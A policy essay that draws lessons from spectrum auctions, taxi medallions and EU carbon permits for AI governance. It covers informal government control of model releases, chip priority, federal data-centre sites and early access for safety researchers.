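The first auction raised $617 million in five days, and by August 2023, 100 auctions had raised more than $233 billion, according to FCC (2023). Critics had warned that phone companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, reply that a company charges what the market will bear, whatever it paid for its licence. They report that operators with free licences charged no less than operators that had bought theirs. Both worked for the FCC, which ran the auctions, but landlords behave the same way. Someone who inherits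 a flat doesn't usually rent it out for less than a neighbour who bought one. The argument doesn't hold if the government sells too few licences in order to get a better price for each.

The FCC's biggest mistake was to lend bidders the money. It reserved one group of licences for small businesses and for companies owned by women or minorities, and let the winners pay over ten years at low interest. They bid $10.2 billion, which was more than twice what larger companies had bid in an earlier auction, after adjusting for population and bandwidth. Winners could keep their licences if the value rose and go bankrupt if it fell. One filed for bankruptcy while owing $1.3 billion.

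NextWave, another winner, also went bankrupt. The FCC cancelled its licences and sold them to others, but a court ruled that bankruptcy law didn't allow this. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2002), a member complained that a proposed settlement would give NextWave $6 billion, although it had paid only $500 million of the $4.5 billion it had bid. The settlement collapsed, and the Supreme Court ruled for NextWave in 2003. An AI licence auction should therefore require the winners to pay at once, as the FCC began to do in late 1997.

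The revenue also affected how Congress managed spectrum. In 1993 Congress told the FCC not to consider revenue when deciding how companies could use each frequency. A few years later, it ordered an auction of frequencies that the FCC had already set aside for satellite radio. Congress let the FCC's auction power lapse in 2023 and didn't restore it for more than two years, while members disagreed over wider spectrum bills, some of which promised the proceeds to particular programmes. The 2025 law that restored the power set a timetable designed to meet budget targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026).

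Auctions don't spread licences widely, either. The FCC sold 200 licences for $3.57 billion in June 2026, according to its *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). Seventeen companies qualified to bid and seven won licences, but Verizon alone paid $3.16 billion (Telecompetitor, *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*). Up to $3.3 billion of the proceeds had to cover money the government had already borrowed for other programmes (FCC, 2026).

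### New York's taxi medallions

In 1937 New York City limited the number of taxis that could pick up passengers on the street. Each needed a medallion, a metal plate fixed to the bonnet. Medallions originally cost $10, and owners could sell them. The city kept the number below 14,000 for decades while demand grew, and by 2014 some medallions sold for more than $1 million.

Many drivers never received this rent. Companies owned more than half of the medallions and leased taxis to drivers for over $100 a shift. Other drivers borrowed heavily to buy a medallion, often from someone who had paid much less.

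Gordon Tullock described this problem in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). If a medallion brings in $70,000 a year above ordinary earnings and investors want a 7 per cent return, it sells for $1 million. The person who got it for $10 makes almost $1 million by selling it. The buyer earns only the ordinary 7 per cent, but loses the $1 million if the city removes the cap. The people who would lose most from competition are therefore often buyers who earned only an ordinary return.

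Medallion owners fought to keep the cap on taxis. In 2011 New York State allowed a new kind of taxi to pick up passengers outside central Manhattan. The owners sued and lost in the state's highest court in 2013. Uber and similar apps hurt them much more, because passengers could now book cars that didn't need medallions. By 2018 about 80,000 cars worked for the apps in New York, and medallions sold for less than $200,000. Lenders also sued the city for letting the apps compete.

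New York City also profited from high medallion prices. Brian Rosenthal reported in the *New York Times* in 2019 that the city had made more than $855 million from selling medallions and taxing private sales, and had advertised medallions as a good investment. It had planned to sell another 2,000 but sold only a few hundred before prices collapsed. In 2021, after drivers went on hunger strike, the city agreed to pay part of many owners' loans and guarantee the rest.

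Passengers gained from the new competition. Cohen and colleagues, some of whom worked for Uber, estimated in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (2016) that in 2015 passengers in four American cities, including New York, got $2.9 billion more in value from Uber's basic service than they paid for it. The estimate doesn't subtract the losses of taxi owners, but the gain to passengers suggests why New York couldn't protect the medallions forever.

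Companies that got their rights for free also resist competition. In 2000 the FCC planned to license hundreds of small local FM radio stations. Established broadcasters said these would interfere with their signals, and Congress blocked most of the new stations in cities. In 2003 a study Congress had ordered found little risk of interference, but the restrictions lasted until January 2011.

An AI licence would cause fewer problems if it expired after a few years and its holder couldn't sell it. No one could then buy one at a price that assumed licences would stay scarce for decades. But a short licence would be worth less, so its holder would have less reason to be careful.

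### European carbon permits

Since 2005, power stations and factories in the European Union have needed a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. For the first eight years, governments gave power companies most of their permits free, partly to win the industry's support, but the companies still raised electricity prices.

They did so because a company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it. Suppose a gas-fired power station emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and a permit to emit one tonne sells for €20. Each megawatt-hour uses up €8 of permits, so the company will run the station only if the electricity price covers the fuel and the €8. If stations like this one set the market price, that price rises by €8.

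Suppose the station generates 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, emits a million tonnes and receives a million free permits. Customers pay an extra €20 million, and the company keeps it all because its costs haven't changed. If the government auctions the permits instead, the electricity price is the same but the €20 million goes to the public. An auction still doesn't collect every profit the permits create, because a nuclear power station with the same output gains €20 million in either case by selling at the higher price without needing permits.

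Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen's *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (2006) estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed on between 60 and 100 per cent of the value of their carbon permits to customers. Fabra and Reguant's *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (2014) found that an extra euro of emissions costs in Spain raised the price of electricity by more than 80 cents on average.

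In a 2008 report for the environmental group WWF, the consultancy Point Carbon predicted that power companies in five countries would make €23 billion to €71 billion in windfall profits from 2008 to 2012. The true figure was probably lower, because the recession soon brought permit prices down.

Most power companies have had to buy their permits since 2013, although some poorer countries could keep giving them away. Manufacturers kept many of their free permits by arguing that they would otherwise lose business to foreign competitors. A 2023 law is due to phase out free permits for steel, cement and several other industries between 2026 and 2034, while charging importers for the emissions from making foreign goods.

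The auctions have raised more than €200 billion, mostly for national governments. Part of the money goes to the Innovation Fund, which supports new low-carbon technology. The fund is the closest precedent here for financing research by selling a right that a government made scarce. It receives the proceeds from about 530 million permits, which would raise about €40 billion by 2030 at €75 each, but only €26.5 billion at €50.

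An earlier fund sold 300 million permits after the price had fallen, raising €2.1 billion, or €7 per permit. The money was meant partly for carbon capture, which stores carbon dioxide underground instead of releasing it. The EU's auditors reported in 2018 that the fund hadn't produced any successful carbon-capture projects. Low permit prices had reduced both the fund's income and companies' incentive to invest in the technology.

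If the government sells an AI developer chip-hours for $2 that could be resold for $3, the developer has no more reason to cut its prices than the power companies had when they received their permits. Its customers would benefit only if the discount led it to offer more services or if competition forced it to share the gain. A firm that is given a valuable right keeps the rent, so a government that wants safety work in return has to ask for it when granting the right.

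### Control over model releases in 2026

No American law requires a licence to release an AI model, but in the summer of 2026 government decisions determined when the public could use new models from two developers. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounted to licensing without the approval of Congress. The organisation, a left-leaning think tank, describes these events:

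- On 2 June, President Trump signed the order that set up the voluntary scheme for showing models to the government.
- On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.
- On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of "trusted partners", at the government's request, and told officials who they were.
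- On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.
- In early August, the administration reportedly completed its rules for the voluntary scheme but didn't publish them.

The administration's answer is in the June order, which says it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so the request probably had much of the force of a binding order.

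OpenAI's partners gained 12 days of exclusive access, and Anthropic's competitors had a chance to win its customers while its models were unavailable. The government hasn't published the criteria for either decision, and no one has reported that a developer had to fund safety research in return for approval. OpenAI lost sales during the delay, so the arrangement created a rent for some companies but no revenue for the government.

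The Center for American Progress warns that a president could give early access to his own party, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy, which it says makes it impossible to tell whether a decision was made for safety or as a favour.

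Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, similarly complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". It proposes that a regulator publish minimum safety standards and test whether developers meet them. The government could still stop a model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The FCC's hearings were slow and expensive, but applicants at least knew the criteria and could appeal.

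### Priority for scarce chips

Some members of Congress have tried to give American companies first choice of advanced chips. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of a defence bill, would have made chip makers offer their most powerful products to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Negotiators removed it from the final bill that December. Microsoft supported the act, while Nvidia opposed it and said its sales abroad didn't deprive American customers of chips.

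The Commerce Department adopted a weaker form of priority in January 2026, when it agreed to consider licences for selling the H200 chip to China. The seller has to certify that there are enough chips for American customers and that its exports won't delay their orders. It also can't ship China more than half as many chips as it sells in the United States.

Both rules favour buyers based on where they are, however carefully they develop AI, and neither requires them to spend anything on safety. First choice is worth most to a company with money ready, although supporters of the GAIN AI Act said the bill would help start-ups and universities. If 10,000 chips become available at $30,000 each, a large cloud company can buy them all for $300 million, while a university group that needs 50 may still be waiting for its grant.

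A law giving American buyers first choice of those 10,000 chips could require that 5 per cent, or 500 chips, be reserved for approved safety researchers. The researchers could then buy them at the list price without having to outbid the largest companies. They would still need money, so the reservation would work best alongside a fund.

### Federal land and faster permits

A developer can also get ahead by finding land and electricity for a data centre sooner. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to lease federal sites to companies that would build data centres for frontier AI. Companies would have competed for the sites and paid the full cost of building and running the data centres. In return for the sites, they would also have had to meet security standards and work with the government to assess the national-security risks of models on the sites,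 but the order didn't require them to pay for safety research.

President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that speeds up permits and offers federal land and financial support. A data-centre project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it needs more than 100 megawatts of additional electricity, and officials can also approve other projects. The new order has no safety conditions. That month, the energy department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as sites for data centres.

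Large cloud companies and frontier developers can easily meet the thresholds, but small laboratories would find it hard. The thresholds make some sense if the aim is to build large data centres quickly, because officials have limited time to review projects. But a company that opens its data centre a year early gains a year's use of it over its competitors. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, a moderate advantage of this kind can reduce safety, even when the government gives it to the more careful firm.

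The government can easily attach safety conditions to a lease, because it owns the land and a company that dislikes the terms can choose another site. The energy department could auction the leases and spend the proceeds on safety testing if Congress let it keep the money. It could also charge less in return for a share of the data centre's compute. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 2 per cent share would give outside researchers the use of 2,000.

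### Newcomers, open models and outside researchers

Favouring a few developers makes it harder for others to catch up, even if the government never refuses anyone. The established companies already know the officials, have tested models with them and have the money to wait. A new laboratory can't prepare for criteria it hasn't seen, and a two-month delay could use up much of its money. Investors will respond to that risk by demanding a larger stake or backing an established company instead.

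Informal control is especially awkward for companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI could give a few partners access to GPT-5.6 and open it to everyone later. The developer of an open-weight model can't take it back once people have downloaded it, and any partner with early access could pass on a copy. Officials unsure about such a model would therefore have to either block it completely or give up control. Blocking may be right for a dangerous model, but without a published standard the developer can't know what would make its model acceptable. The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review restrictions on open models too.

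Safety researchers would also have less freedom if fewer companies published open models. Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, change it and publish the results without asking its developer. For the most capable closed models, they need permission, and people whom developers or officials already trust usually get it first. A researcher who has embarrassed a developer may have to wait until the public release, when a warning comes too late to affect that release.

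A law could reserve some early access for independent researchers and let a public body decide who qualifies. If more groups qualified than a developer could supervise, the body could choose among them by lottery. The cellular lotteries failed because almost anyone could enter and sell a winning licence. In this lottery, only qualified researchers could enter, and they couldn't sell or transfer their places. Neither the developer nor the government could use the draw to keep out its critics.
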